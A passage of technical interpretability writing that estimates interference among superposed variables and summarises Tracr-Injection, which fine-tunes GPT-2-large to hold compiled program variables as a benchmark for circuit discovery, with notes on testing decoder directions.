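Computing with overlapping variables is harder than storing them. Suppose 100 of 32,768 variables are active at strength 1, their directions in 2,304 dimensions are random, and each layer treats a reading above 0.5 as true. Interference is typically about $\sqrt{100/2304} \approx 0.21$, so about 0.8% of the inactive variables, or roughly 270, would read as true. At most 36 variables could be active at once if only about one inactive variable were to read as true. A trained $W$ can do better by reducing the overlap between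 variables that occur together, but any remaining errors enter the next layer's computation and make the known values of later variables wrong.

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, added a few compiled variables to an existing language model instead of building a large compiled one. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large so that a learned linear map could recover a compiled model's residual stream from GPT-2-large's activations. A penalty kept the fine-tuned model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. The fine-tuned model reached 99.9% accuracy on checking brackets, 99.2% on counting letters and 95.0% on addition. Adding noise to the subspace that the map uses hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model uses that subspace too.

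On sequences three times as long as those in its training data, the model still checked brackets correctly 98.5% of the time, but its accuracy at counting fell to 2.8%. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that it probably doesn't represent the same variables on inputs very different from those it trained on.

They proposed these models as a benchmark for circuit discovery and didn't train autoencoders on them. As a test of decoder directions, the linear map has the same drawback as logistic regression on overlapping features, because the best direction for reading a variable can differ from the direction the model writes it in. Comparing activations on inputs that differ in only one variable would give a better estimate. The paired programs could also go into two copies of GPT-2-large, where A and B would sit among thousands of natural features. The copy with program 2 might still develop its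 own direction for the pair, because the training only requires that A and B be readable.
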